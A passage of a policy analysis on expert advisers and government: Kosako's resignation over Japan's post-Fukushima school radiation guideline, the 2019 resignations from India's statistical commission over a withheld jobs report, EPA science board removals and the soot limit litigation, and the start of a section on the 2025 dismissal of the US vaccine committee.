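The campaign against the guideline was well under way when Kosako resigned. By 29 April, 800 groups and 34,000 individuals had signed a petition for a much lower limit. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War wrote to the education minister the same day to object to the 20 mSv guideline. A few days later hundreds of parents met in Fukushima City to plan protests. On 2 May about 350 parents and other residents went to parliament, put soil from a Fukushima schoolyard in front of officials and asked the government to remove the contaminated soil.

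The ministry started with the soil. On 11 May it told school boards they could reduce doses by burying the topsoil in one place or swapping it with the cleaner layer underneath. The next day, the Japan Medical Association said the scientific basis for 20 mSv was unclear. On 17 May the government's emergency headquarters promised prompt action on soil at Fukushima's schools.

On 23 May, 70 parents came from Fukushima by bus and formed a human chain around the ministry with 650 supporters. They wanted to see the minister, Yoshiaki Takaki, but met Itaru Watanabe, a deputy director-general. FoE Japan's *MEXT Building Circled by a Human Chain* lists their three demands: that the ministry withdraw the 20 mSv standard, send the prefecture its 1 mSv goal in writing, and take over responsibility for reducing children's exposure, including the cost. Watanabe told them that the ministry did not regard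 20 mSv as a safety standard, was already working towards 1 mSv and planned to review the guideline after the summer holidays. The parents answered that schools had stopped trying to reduce exposure because of the April notice. Several members of parliament from the opposition and governing parties attended, and some argued that the ministry's policy broke the law.

The ministry issued its new notice four days later. In the official English text (MEXT, 2011), it promised to "aim to reduce the annual dose that pupils and others receive in school", with a target of "1 mSv or less this fiscal year", but kept the "1–20 mSv indicated in the interim policy as a guide level". It also offered to pay for soil work at any school with a reading of 1 microsievert an hour or more.

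So the ministry met the parents' second demand and part of the third, but not the first. The six campaign groups behind the demonstration still claimed victory, arguing in a joint statement published by FoE Japan (2011) that the ministry had in effect abandoned the 20 mSv standard without admitting it. Greenpeace (2011), one of the six, noted more cautiously in its timeline that the 20 mSv level remained.

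The new target was also less demanding than it looked. It covered only time at school, and because the fiscal year begins on 1 April, it probably left out the heavy exposure of March. The day before the notice, MEXT's *Results of Monitoring by Simple Integrated Dosimeters (Summary)* (2011) put the average dose at school at about 0.31 mSv a year, so most schools had already met the target. The old threshold of 3.8 microsieverts an hour no longer affected any school either, since none had exceeded it in the 19 May measurements, according to MEXT's *Results of Air Dose Rate Monitoring at Schools, etc., in Fukushima Prefecture* (2011).

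The money for soil removal made more practical difference. The 55 worst-affected schools had averaged 4.1 microsieverts an hour in early April. By the summer, workers had removed the topsoil at 52 of them, and the average had fallen to 0.5 (MEXT). Some of that fall would have happened anyway as the short-lived radioactive material decayed, and some schools had started work on their soil before the funding offer.

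### How much the resignation contributed

The parents' campaign explains the May notice better than the resignation does. Edano defended the guideline the morning after Kosako left, and the ministry did not change the standard for four weeks. Four days after the demonstration, it put in writing the goal that the parents had asked Watanabe to write down. By then the soil programme was already under way, and falling radiation levels had made the lower figure easy to concede. Kan's government was also weak, which probably helped. A Kyodo poll reported by ABC7 found that 76% of people thought he was not showing enough leadership in the crisis, up from 63.7% in late March. Kyodo published the poll the day after Kosako resigned, so the resignation cannot have caused much of that rise.

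Kosako gave the campaign new authority, because parents could now quote the prime minister's own adviser. Sekiya counts his remarks among the factors behind the government's later move from 20 mSv to 1 mSv, along with those of Tatsuhiko Kodama, a University of Tokyo professor. Kodama angrily criticised the government before a parliamentary committee on 27 July. This was two months after the May notice, so he can only have influenced later decisions, and he did so through testimony rather than a resignation. The ministry would probably have issued something like the May notice if Kosako had stayed, though perhaps a little later.

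### The 1 mSv target and public trust

On 26 August the ministry formally replaced the 3.8 figure with 1 microsievert an hour. FoE Japan and its allies credited pressure from Japanese citizens and critics abroad, but objected that the new level still exceeded the 0.6 at which Japanese workplaces must set up a radiation control area. The ministry had no plans to restrict outdoor activity above the new level, according to *Ministry to provide radiation levels at schools online 24/7*, an August press report. Officials estimated that a child at a school with that reading would receive about 0.5 mSv in a school year.

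The government also adopted 1 mSv a year as a long-term goal for whole communities, and converted it into 0.23 microsieverts an hour, including natural background radiation. The hourly figure became the rough standard for decontamination across a large area, and 1 mSv later became the basis for stricter limits on food. Shunichi Tanaka, a former head of Japan's nuclear regulator, told Sekiya that people came to believe a place was unsafe unless someone had decontaminated it. Hideaki Karaki, a former vice-president of the Science Council of Japan, blamed Kosako's resignation for reinforcing a "1mSv myth". This is a little unfair to Kosako, who had said that 5 mSv, or even 10 mSv for a short time, could be acceptable, though his resignation over 20 mSv was much easier to remember than those qualifications.

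Public trust in radiation experts had begun to fall before Kosako resigned. One adviser to Fukushima Prefecture gave a reassuring lecture in Iitate on 25 March, and the government designated the whole village for evacuation within weeks. Critics called such scientists "government bootlickers", and a website listed them by name. Kosako's resignation probably deepened the distrust, because one of the government's own advisers was now accusing it of ignoring the rules. It may have raised trust in him and lowered trust in the experts who stayed.

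Those experts had more say over what happened next. Sasaki (2026), a former ICRP member, writes in a memoir that he and seven others joined a separate panel of government advisers on 1 April 2011. That December, members of the panel contributed to a report on the health effects of 20 mSv a year, the figure the government used for evacuation. The report strongly influenced decisions on when residents could return, and was heavily criticised. The government kept 20 mSv as the condition for lifting evacuation orders, with 1 mSv only as a long-term goal. The panel lasted until 2021. Kosako wrote in 2018 that the government had made little use of what he and his colleagues knew about large nuclear accidents, and that he still felt ashamed of it.

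## India's statistical commission and the withheld jobs report, 2019

In January 2019 the last two independent members of India's National Statistical Commission resigned, partly because the government had not published an unemployment report that the commission had approved. A newspaper printed the main findings three days later. The government published the report on 31 May, the day after Narendra Modi began his second term as prime minister.

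### A commission without a statute

In 2001 an official review chaired by C. Rangarajan recommended a permanent commission, established by law, to set standards for India's official statistics. It suggested starting with a government order, and the government created the commission by resolution in 2005, according to *Performance Review of National Statistical Commission (NSC)* (2025), a report by the Indian parliament's Standing Committee on Finance. By 2019 the government had still not passed the law.

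The commission is supposed to have seven members. Five are part-time outsiders, including the chair. The other two are officials: the chief executive of NITI Aayog, a government think tank, and the chief statistician, who is the commission's secretary and also runs the statistics ministry. By January 2019 three of the five outside places were vacant (Scroll.in's *All members of National Statistical Commission resign* (2019)). No law obliged the government to fill them, whereas the British government had been legally required to fill the vet's seat on its drugs council.

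The commission's formal role went beyond giving advice. In 2006 the cabinet gave it the job of overseeing the National Sample Survey Office, which carried out the big household surveys, and the release of the office's survey reports (National Statistical Commission's *Annual Report 2019-20*). Normally the commission approved a report and the survey office then put it on its website. But the commission had no legal power to make the ministry publish a report.

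### The report of 5 December

Between July 2017 and June 2018, the survey office collected data from 102,113 households for the Periodic Labour Force Survey, a new annual study of employment. The last official survey figures of this kind were from 2011–12. The new survey was the first comprehensive jobs study by a government agency since Modi abruptly banned high-value banknotes in November 2016, a policy many economists blamed for destroying jobs.

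P. C. Mohanan, a government statistician for more than 30 years, joined the commission in 2017 and became its acting chair in November 2018. He told Reuters, in an interview published by NDTV, that the commission had approved the report on 5 December and expected it to appear soon afterwards. When it did not, he asked senior officials why. In late January he flew to Delhi to see the chief statistician, Pravin Srivastava, but got no explanation that satisfied him. He and J. V. Meenakshi, a professor at the Delhi School of Economics, resigned on 28 January, about 17 months before their terms were due to end, leaving only the two officials on the commission.

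Mohanan never said that the report was his only reason for resigning. He told Scroll.in that he resigned mainly because the members were not "making any effective contribution". He told IndiaSpend, in *How India Can Make Official Statistics Credible* (2019), that the government had been sidelining the commission, including when launching major statistical projects.

The members' other specific grievance was that the government had not consulted them before publishing recalculated growth figures for past years in November 2018. The new figures showed lower growth under the previous, Congress-led government than had been reported before. They differed significantly from those of a panel the commission had set up, according to BloombergQuint's *After Statistical Commission's Members Quit, Government Tries Damage Control*. Mohanan also objected to NITI Aayog's part in the release, since a policy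 think tank does not normally present official statistics.

### Had the members complained first?

The ministry replied on 30 January that the two members had "not expressed" these concerns in any of the commission's meetings in the previous few months (The Wire). Edano had made a similar complaint about Kosako, who resigned the day before he was due to meet the prime minister. If true, the complaint matters because an adviser who leaves without first objecting internally gives the government no chance to put things right.

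The ministry's statement covered only meetings, and Mohanan said he had raised the delay with officials directly. The government partly supported his account the next day, when it said it had "explained to the members" that it would decide when to release the report (NDTV). It probably would not have needed to explain this if nobody had asked. The objection therefore looks weak on the jobs report. A formal resolution demanding publication would have left a clearer record, but the commission had already approved the report, and Mohanan went to see the chief statistician, the person he needed to persuade.

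The objection is stronger for the growth figures. The ministry said that the commission had urged it to finish them, that a separate expert committee had approved the method, and that the commission had discussed the figures afterwards. If so, Mohanan and Meenakshi could have recorded their disagreement in the minutes of at least one meeting.

Amitabh Kant, the chief executive of NITI Aayog and a member of the commission, challenged the report's approval. In NITI Aayog's *India's Employment Scenario*, first published as two newspaper articles in February 2019, he wrote that nobody had sent him the report and that Mohanan was the only member at the meeting of 5 December. Mohanan answered that the minutes recorded the approval. If Kant's account is accurate, the approval meant less than the phrase "approved by the commission" suggests. But the commission had so few members partly because the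 government had left three seats vacant, and a separate panel of labour statistics experts had also approved the report.

### The leak and the election

On 31 January the newspaper *Business Standard* published Jha's *Unemployment rate at four-decade high of 6.1% in 2017-18*. According to the leaked report, unemployment was at its highest since 1972–73. The rate had been 2.2% in 2011–12.

A general election was due by May. Rahul Gandhi, the president of Congress, called the figures a "national disaster" and contrasted them with Modi's promise of 20 million jobs a year, as Business Day (2019) reported. The finance minister said the report was an unapproved draft. On 12 April another minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, said, "There is no such report."

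Kant made a more serious argument, that the new survey could not be compared with the old ones because it chose households differently. It gave more weight to households with several members who had finished ten years of school, and he thought young people still studying might say they were looking for work. He also pointed out that the survey implied a smaller population than in 2011–12, although India's population had grown. Mohanan and Kar defended the survey's methods in *NSSO jobs data discredited as it challenges carefully cultivated narratives*. Kant's argument is a reason to doubt the claim of a 45-year high, but not really a reason to withhold the 6.1% figure, which the government could have published with a warning.

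The government released the report on 31 May. The official unemployment rate was 6.1%, and Srivastava told reporters that it would be "unfair to compare it with the past" (NDTV). By then Modi's party had won 303 of the 542 seats filled in the lower house (PRS Legislative Research (2019)). It is unknown how many votes the jobs figures changed, but voters re-elected the government that had withheld them.

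### Attention, the leak and the date of publication

The resignations drew attention to the report. Several news organisations covered them and the missing survey before the leak. Within two days of the resignations, the ministry had issued a public statement and Srivastava had admitted to HuffPost India that there was "a bit of a delay". He said the report would take at least another month.

Mohanan achieved this without revealing the report's findings. When HuffPost India asked him whether its findings on the job market were grim, he refused to answer, saying only that the report was finished, that the commission had approved it and that the government had not released it. An adviser who cannot disclose a confidential document may still be able to tell the public that it exists. Journalists, opposition politicians and researchers then know what to ask for, and officials find it harder to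 drop the document quietly. When Pradhan denied that there was a report, Mohanan could point to the minutes. He might have made the same statements while staying on as acting chair, but they would probably have got less coverage.

It is much less certain that the resignations prompted the leak. The story appeared three days later and mentioned them in its opening paragraph, which suggests a connection. An official with a copy may have decided to follow the members' example, or the newspaper may have hurried to print something it already had. But on 11 January, before anyone resigned, the same reporter, Somesh Jha, had revealed the findings of another unpublished jobs survey, by the government's Labour Bureau (HuffPost India), so he evidently had good sources already. Mohanan said he was not the source of the leak. An official inquiry could not identify the source and noted that any of more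 than 20 people at the approval meetings could have shared the file (Scroll.in).

There is no good evidence that the resignations brought publication forward. Mohanan said the report had been due in December 2018 and that the government held it back for almost six months. The resignations did not get it out before the election. The statistics minister told parliament in July that the results had always been due on 30 May (Scroll.in's *Centre admits unemployment data was leaked* (2019)), which would make them a day late. The minister's account is hard to reconcile with Srivastava's estimate in January of "at least a month". It does fit the ministry's statement that it wanted to finish the quarterly figures up to December 2018 first, because it published those on the same day. However, an economist at Jawaharlal Nehru University had pointed out that the annual data were complete long before.

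The resignations and the leak may have helped get the report published, and in its original form. In March the labour statistics panel resolved that nobody should alter it, as Jha reported in *Release NSSO data on employment without any changes, says panel*. Mohanan told The Quint that the published version was the same as the draft the commission had approved. Once the main figures were in the newspapers, any change would have been obvious. The leak alone would have had that effect, so the resignations contributed only if they caused the leak or kept up the pressure after it.

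### The consumer spending survey

The commission had no independent members for five and a half months. "Presently the NSC does not exist," Mohanan told IndiaSpend that spring. In May 2019 the ministry approved merging the survey office with the Central Statistics Office, under the ministry's top civil servant. The idea dated from 2005, but the commission could not comment when the ministry approved it.

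The leak inquiry, which finished in June, found that nobody had told the commission's members to keep the approved report to themselves. It recommended marking future drafts "strictly confidential" and having senior officers supervise the printing. These changes would make it harder for the public to learn about an unpublished report.

A new chair, Bimal Kumar Roy, and three other independent members took their seats on 15 July 2019. Their most important decision concerned another 2017–18 survey, of household spending. India uses this survey to estimate poverty and to set the weights of items in the consumer price index. In November 2019 *Business Standard* reported leaked findings that consumer spending had fallen for the first time in more than four decades. The government said it was withholding the report because of problems with data quality.

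In January 2020 the new commission recommended that the ministry not release the results in their existing form or use them to update other statistics. It had some technical grounds. Fewer households reported buying many items than in 2011–12, perhaps because welfare programmes now supplied those items free or cheaply and the questionnaire did not capture this properly. Interviewers had also had to replace slightly more of the better-off households in the sample. But the government had announced its decision two months earlier, so the commission was only endorsing it. The ministry could have published the results with these warnings, as it had done with the jobs figures.

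Mohanan and Meenakshi could have argued for publishing the spending survey if they had stayed until their terms ended in June 2020. Losing that chance was the clearest drawback of their resignations, though perhaps not a large one, since the ministry had withheld the jobs report even after the commission approved it in December 2018. But without an independent body on its side, the government would have found it harder to present withholding the survey as a technical decision.

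The two surveys suggest that a leak alone does not force a government to publish. Both leaked to the same newspaper, but the government released only the jobs report, which the commission had approved on record and over which two people had publicly resigned. The comparison is imperfect because the spending survey had more obvious technical problems. The Labour Bureau's jobs survey is a closer match to the jobs report. An expert group had approved it in September 2018 and Jha had revealed its findings, but no one is known to have resigned over it. In reply to information requests, the labour ministry would say only that it was "likely to be released shortly" (The Wire).

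India had no usable official figures on household spending between 2011–12 and 2022–23, and the ministry published the later survey only in 2024. Kumar and Sharma (2024) list the delayed jobs report and the unreleased spending survey among the reasons for growing complaints that official statistics have deteriorated. The resignations probably added to that distrust by making the delay public, though Mohanan said he hoped they would lead the government to show the statisticians more respect.

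### Official statistics since 2019

Since 2025 the ministry has released jobs figures every month, and by its own account it has cut the time between a survey and its report from eight or nine months to between 45 and 90 days. It also planned to introduce new base years for its growth, consumer price and industrial production figures between February and May 2026, with the commission overseeing the work. Mohanan wanted data to come out on schedule "whether it is to your liking or not liking", and these changes go some way towards that. But little connects them to his resignation. The ministry attributes them to rising demand for data and to new technology, such as interviewers entering answers directly on a device, and the move to annual jobs surveys began in 2017, before he resigned.

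A steering committee under the commission's chair now approves survey reports for release. Its members include outside experts and representatives of the ministry, the central bank, the states and NITI Aayog. One person could therefore not easily approve a report alone, as Kant said Mohanan had, and NITI Aayog now has a formal part in approving survey results.

The commission remained short of members for years. One place was vacant throughout 2021–22 and two throughout 2022–23, although all five outside places were filled by late 2025. Its mandate includes auditing official statistics, but its only notable audit was of the industrial production index, in 2011.

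Mohanan had called for a statutory commission that reported only to parliament. In 2019 the ministry published a draft bill that would have given the commission a legal basis, full-time members, its own budget and an audit office. The government had reportedly been considering something similar since 2018, so the resignations did not start the idea. The new commission commented on the draft, asking among other things for a mix of full-time and part-time members, but the bill went no further. When the parliamentary finance committee asked about it, the ministry replied that the commission already had enough autonomy and that there was "no such proposal under consideration". In December 2025 the committee still recommended giving the commission full statutory backing.

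## The US Environmental Protection Agency's science boards since 2017

Unlike India's statistical commission, two of the main science boards at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) are established by law, but this did not protect their members from removal. In May 2017 two EPA advisers resigned in protest because the agency had not kept on the scientists who led their group. Within six weeks it had dropped most of their colleagues too. In 2018 the EPA disbanded a panel of experts on fine soot. The experts met independently the next year and recommended a range of much lower limits. In 2024, after a change of president, the EPA adopted a limit within that range. In 2026 a court refused to let the next administration cancel the new limit.

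### The boards and the law behind them

The largest of the boards, the Science Advisory Board, reviews the science behind the EPA's regulations. The Board of Scientific Counselors advises the agency's research office on subjects from chemical safety to fracking. In 2017 it had 18 members, plus subcommittees that did much of the detailed work. Congress has required the EPA to have a Science Advisory Board since 1978, but the EPA set up the Board of Scientific Counselors on its own authority and can close it the same way.

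The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee has only seven members but the strongest legal position of the EPA's science boards. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit six common pollutants to levels that protect public health, and to review those limits every five years. The committee also reviews the limits and recommends changes. By law, its members must include a physician and someone from a state air pollution agency. The EPA's administrator makes the final decision, but must publish reasons if that decision differs in any important respect from the committee's recommendation. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, set out these duties in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Companies, states and campaign groups can ask that court to decide whether the administrator's reasons are good enough.

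### The removals of May 2017

Scott Pruitt, President Trump's first EPA administrator, began by removing members of the Board of Scientific Counselors, but reports differ on how many. The Hill's *Two EPA science board members resign in protest* (2017) reported "at least five". The board's chair, Deborah Swackhamer, said nine, according to Biesecker's *Trump administration hollows out EPA science integrity board* (2017). Reed counted 13 empty seats in *Advisory Committee Shakeup Targets Independent Science and Scientists* (2017).

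Nine members were removed after their first three-year terms ended on 30 April 2017. They would normally have served a second term. Four others left because they had completed their second terms, bringing the number of vacancies to 13. Snider (2017) reported that Swackhamer told a House committee on 23 May that she had five members left.

Pruitt said that "there was no firing", because the nine could apply again. His spokesman said the agency would not "rubber-stamp the last administration's appointees" and might appoint people from industry. A new government can reasonably want open competition for seats, but according to Reed, the EPA had already told the members it was renewing them. One of the nine, Robert Richardson, said he had never heard of anyone not serving two consecutive terms.

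Richardson and Courtney Flint, another of the nine, also chaired a subcommittee on sustainable and healthy communities, which advised on matters such as cleaning up contaminated land. On 12 May two of its members, Carlos Martín of the Urban Institute and the economist Peter Meyer, resigned in a joint letter to the EPA. They wrote that they could not "in good conscience be complicit" in removing their chairs or in "the watering down of credible science", according to *Members of science subcommittee resign in protest* (Bogardus, 2017). They also objected to a proposed $233 million cut to the research office's budget. Martín, who expected the new members to have different views on issues such as climate change, told CNN, "I can't be a prop to bad science."

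Meyer gave a more practical explanation in The New Republic's interview *EPA Science Adviser Quits in Protest Over Firings*. The chairs had the final edit of the subcommittee's reports, and he did not trust whoever would replace them. He also thought that starting again would waste his time. He agreed that resigning might free more seats for people he distrusted, but he expected the EPA to drop the whole subcommittee and wanted people to notice his protest. He hoped others would resign too, and told Bogardus that about half a dozen colleagues were considering it.

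As Meyer had guessed, the acting head of the EPA's research office announced on 19 June that board members whose terms ended in August would not be renewed. This left 3 of the 18 members of the main board and 11 of the 49 on the subcommittees, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Want to Squash Science?* (2017). Reilly (2017), in *38 science advisers get pink slips*, reported that the board had also cancelled its subcommittee meetings for late summer and autumn.

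Martín and Meyer therefore probably gave up no more than a few months on the subcommittee by resigning. Their resignations got some press coverage, but there is no sign that they slowed Pruitt down. The subcommittee advised on research rather than regulations, so there was also no particular decision for them to overturn. Pruitt's supporters could easily dismiss Meyer as partisan because he was running for his local council as a Democrat at the time, whereas the Japanese government could not dismiss Kosako that way.

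Swackhamer, who stayed, probably embarrassed the EPA more than the two members who resigned. Emails made public that June showed that Pruitt's chief of staff had pressed her to change her testimony to Congress. Pruitt replaced her as chair in the autumn. Senior House Democrats wrote to him about the board on 18 May, but House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Democratic Committee Leaders Request Information on the Dismissal of Members* (2017) presents the letter as a response to the nine dismissals, not the two resignations.

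### The rule against grant holders

On 31 October 2017 Pruitt barred EPA grant holders from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He argued that scientists could not give impartial advice to an agency that paid for their research, and said that members of the three boards had received about $77 million in grants over three years. The rule exempted state, local and tribal governments and did not exclude employees of companies the EPA regulates.

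Pruitt's concern had some basis, since an adviser who depends on the EPA's money may hesitate to criticise it. But that would make grant holders too deferential to whoever runs the agency, and Pruitt's allies had complained of a different bias. The rule also excluded many of the university scientists who knew most about pollution, because the EPA pays for much of the research on it.

Advisers with grants had to give up either the grant or their seat. Robyn Wilson, who studies risk at Ohio State University and sat on the Science Advisory Board, refused to give up either, and the EPA removed her. She then joined a lawsuit led by Physicians for Social Responsibility. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, filed separate lawsuits.

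In early 2019 two district judges dismissed the first of these lawsuits, mainly because they thought the choice of advisers was a matter for the agency. But in February 2020 Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, ruled for the Natural Resources Defense Council because the EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for the rule, and she struck it down in April. The appeals court in Boston revived the Union of Concerned Scientists' case in March, holding that judges can enforce the legal requirement for balanced committees. That precedent binds the courts now hearing the dispute over the vaccine committee. On 21 April the D.C. Circuit also held the rule unlawful because the EPA had not explained why it was departing from government-wide ethics rules, which allowed grant holders to serve. The agency announced in June that it would not appeal Cote's ruling.

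The lawsuits ended the rule after two and a half years, which no resignation had done. But the courts did not put anyone back on a board, and they ruled too late to affect the EPA's next major decision on air pollution. The agency's proposal on the soot limits, *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2020), appeared nine days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

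### The panel that met without the EPA

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are specks of soot, dust and chemicals no more than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Scientists link them to heart attacks and aggravated asthma. In 2018 the EPA's limits were 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air for the annual average and 35 for a single day. The clean air committee's seven members could not cover all the research on a pollutant like this, from toxicology to monitoring. For four decades the EPA had therefore added a panel of specialists for each review, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *Summary of Draft PA on PM* (2019).

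In October 2018 Andrew Wheeler, who had taken over from Pruitt, disbanded the panel on fine particles and left the review to the seven committee members. In December the panel's former members wrote to the committee, asking it to recommend that the EPA withdraw Pruitt's grant rule and a 2018 memorandum that had changed how the agency reviewed its limits (Former CASAC PM Review Panel members (2018)). Seventeen of them sent further comments in 2019. That April even the committee, which Pruitt and Wheeler had largely appointed, asked Wheeler to bring the panel back or appoint a similar one. He gave the committee a pool of consultants instead.

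The former members met on 10 and 11 October 2019, exactly a year after Wheeler disbanded them. The Union of Concerned Scientists hosted the meeting and posted recordings of both days. Christopher Frey, an engineer and former chair of the clean air committee, led the panel. At least 20 of the original 26 members took part without pay and followed official procedures, including the rules on open meetings and ethics, according to the UNC School of Public Health, where one of them taught.

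The panel agreed that both limits for fine particles were too high, and recommended an annual limit of 8 to 10 micrograms and a daily limit of 25 to 30. "There is no way for EPA to spin this otherwise," Frey said in a statement published by Common Dreams (2019). The members published their letter on 22 October, two days before the official committee met to discuss the same evidence (Goldman 2019, *The Experts Have Spoken*).

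They also filed the letter with the EPA as a public comment. The agency has to answer significant comments on a proposed rule, and a court reviewing the rule can read them. The panel's members expected little from Wheeler but were optimistic that judges would listen, according to E&E News' *Panel touts tougher soot standards, hopes courts will help*. British ministers, by contrast, did not have to answer David Nutt's independent committee.

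A public comment carries less weight than official advice. If the clean air committee had recommended a limit of 8 to 10, Wheeler would have had to explain why he rejected it. Instead the committee split. Some members wanted a lower limit because studies had found harm in places where the air was already cleaner than the limit required. Others thought the evidence linking fine particles to deaths and serious illness was too uncertain. In December 2020 Wheeler sided with those who wanted to keep the limit at 12. The official panel could not have outvoted the committee, but its specialists might have persuaded some undecided or sceptical members. By disbanding the panel, Wheeler made a divided committee more likely, and he could then use the division to support his decision.

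Several states and campaign groups sued over the 2020 decision, but no judge has ruled on it, so the former panel members have not had the court review they wanted. The court put the case on hold in early 2021, when the new Biden administration asked for time to reconsider the decision, and the case was still on hold in June 2026.

### The reset of 2021 and the new limit

In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed the members of both the clean air committee and the Science Advisory Board, more than 40 advisers in all. He argued that the previous administration had damaged the boards' independence, including by excluding grant holders. Two of the dismissed advisers, including Tony Cox, the clean air committee's former chair, sued on the ground that the new boards lacked balance, but a federal judge rejected their claim. Regan had better reasons than Pruitt,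 but his method was similar, and he made it easier for the next administration to justify its own mass dismissal.

Several members of the shadow panel now worked for the government. Frey joined the EPA's research office and later ran it. Lianne Sheppard, a biostatistician who had served on the disbanded panel and sued over the grant rule, became chair of the clean air committee. Regan also appointed a new expert panel on particles that included several members of the old one.

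In 2022 the committee agreed unanimously that the annual limit on fine particles, 12 micrograms per cubic meter, was too high. A majority recommended 8 to 10, the same range the shadow panel had recommended, and a minority recommended 10 to 11. In March 2024 the EPA published a new annual limit of 9.

| | Annual limit (micrograms per cubic metre) | Daily limit (micrograms per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|
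| Shadow panel, 2019 | 8–10 | 25–30 |
| EPA decision, 2020 | 12 | 35 |
| Official committee, 2022 (majority) | 8–10 | 25–30 |
| Official committee, 2022 (minority) | 10–11 | 35 |
| EPA decision, 2024 | 9 | 35 |

The decisions of 2020 and 2024 differed partly because the two administrators used the evidence differently. Each study of soot and health reports the average pollution where its subjects lived, and the link to illness is most certain around that level. Wheeler took the mean of those averages across the main American studies, 13.5, and concluded that a limit of 12 was already strict enough. Regan used the lowest average, 9.3, and set the limit a little below it. He also had newer studies, some of which better ruled out other explanations for the illness.

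Two members of the earlier committee also served on the new one. One of them had supported keeping the limit at 12 in the previous review, but the newer evidence persuaded this adviser that it was too high. This change, which the adviser's politics cannot explain, is the best sign that the 2022 advice did not result only from choosing different advisers.

### The second Trump administration and the courts

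In January 2025, about a week after President Trump returned to office, the EPA dismissed everyone on the clean air committee and the Science Advisory Board. In July it announced that it would abolish the research office that the Board of Scientific Counselors had advised. The agency's children's health committee (CHPAC) has had no members since their terms ended in February 2026. That September, former members wrote to the administrator, Lee Zeldin, to ask for new appointments, pointing out that the administration's own children's health strategy had given the committee a job to do (Former CHPAC members, 2026).

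The EPA found it harder to remove the 2024 limit than to remove the advisers who had recommended it. Business groups and Republican-led states challenged the limit as soon as the EPA issued it, and the court heard their case in December 2024. Zeldin's EPA first asked for time to review the limit and said it intended to write a new rule. In November 2025 it instead asked the court to strike the limit down. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, explains that this would have let the agency avoid the normal process of proposing a replacement and taking public comments.

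The EPA argued that Regan had needed to carry out a "thorough review" of all the science before changing the limit but had only updated the previous one, and that he should have considered the cost. On 26 June 2026 three judges unanimously rejected both arguments. They held that the law requires a thorough review every five years but lets the EPA act sooner without one when new science appears. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that the agency may not consider cost when it sets these limits.

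The judges also found that Regan had explained his change of course well enough. They listed the official committee's unanimous recommendation among his reasons and noted the member who had changed position, but they did not mention the shadow panel.

On 17 July a federal judge in California ordered the EPA to decide by 6 February 2027 which areas breach the new soot limit of 9 micrograms per cubic metre (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026)). States have to draw up plans to clean the air there. *Breathing the Consequences* (2025), by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that supports the limit, estimated that 75 million people live in counties that exceed it. On 28 August the US Chamber of Commerce, other business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to review the June ruling (U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026)). The limit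 was still in force in mid-November (Jones, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (2026)), but the EPA had not yet named the areas that breach it.

### Why the limit fell and why it survived

The change of government is the best explanation for the lower limit. Wheeler kept the limit at 12 even though the shadow panel's letter and some members of his own committee supported a lower one, and EPA staff scientists had also found reasons to tighten it. Biden ordered a review of the 2020 decision on his first day in office. Any administrator he chose would probably have reopened it, whether or not the former panel had met.

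The shadow panel may have influenced the new limit. It had worked out a range in public, following the official procedures, and some of its members then helped to write the official advice. But they were obvious candidates for those posts anyway, and they might well have reached the same range from the same studies. Their earlier work did not noticeably speed up the review, which took almost three years from Regan's announcement in June 2021 to the new limit. The panel's clearest, though more modest, achievement was to prevent Wheeler from presenting his decision as the view of the country's air pollution experts, many of whom he had removed from the process.

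After voters chose a government that opposed the limit, lawsuits protected it, and they depended on people outside the EPA. When the agency changed sides, only the states and the health and environmental groups that had joined the case to support the limit still defended it. The health groups asked the court to stop waiting and decide. Without the states and these groups, the judges would have heard only from opponents of the limit and might have granted the EPA's request without a full ruling.

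The limit's defenders won in court with a record that official advisers had helped to create. By then, none of the members who had recommended the limit were still on the committee, but the EPA could not remove their advice from the record. This is a reason for scientists to return to a board when a government that wants their advice invites them, even if they expect a later government to dismiss them.

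## The dismissal of the US vaccine advisory committee in 2025

The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed every member of the government's vaccine committee on 9 June 2025, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency had removed its advisers in several rounds over eight years. Several senior officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the agency that the committee advises, resigned in protest that summer, but the government then weakened its vaccine recommendations. Medical societies had meanwhile sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge suspended most of the changes and 13 of Kennedy's appointments. The committee has not met since.

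### What the committee's votes trigger

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and at what age. Its working groups study the research and draft proposals. The full committee debates these in public, weighing benefits, harms, cost and practicality, and then votes. The CDC's director decides whether to adopt the committee's recommendations. Each year the committee also votes on the vaccination schedules that doctors use for children and adults.

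In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the federal judge Brian Murphy listed the legal consequences that Congress has attached to this advice. Private insurers must cover recommended vaccines at no cost to the patient. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the veterans' health system have similar duties. The committee itself decides which vaccines the federal government buys for poorer children under the Vaccines for Children programme. A 1986 law set up a no-fault compensation scheme for vaccine injuries, which covers a vaccine only if the CDC recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women. Many state laws also refer to the CDC's recommendations.

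A vote by this committee therefore matters more than a vote by an FDA drug committee, which the agency can disregard. Congress wrote this committee into several laws but did not protect its members from dismissal.

### Kennedy's reasons for the removal

Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years before he became health secretary. During his confirmation hearing he promised senators that he would not alter the committee, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*. CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, has persistently criticised his policies. On 27 May 2025 he announced, without consulting the committee, that the CDC would stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. He dismissed all 17 committee members 13 days later.

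He argued in the *Wall Street Journal* the same day that the members had too many financial ties to drug companies, that the committee approved almost any vaccine put in front of it, and that the public would not trust vaccines again without a completely new panel. He also complained that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, most of them in 2024, so the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028.

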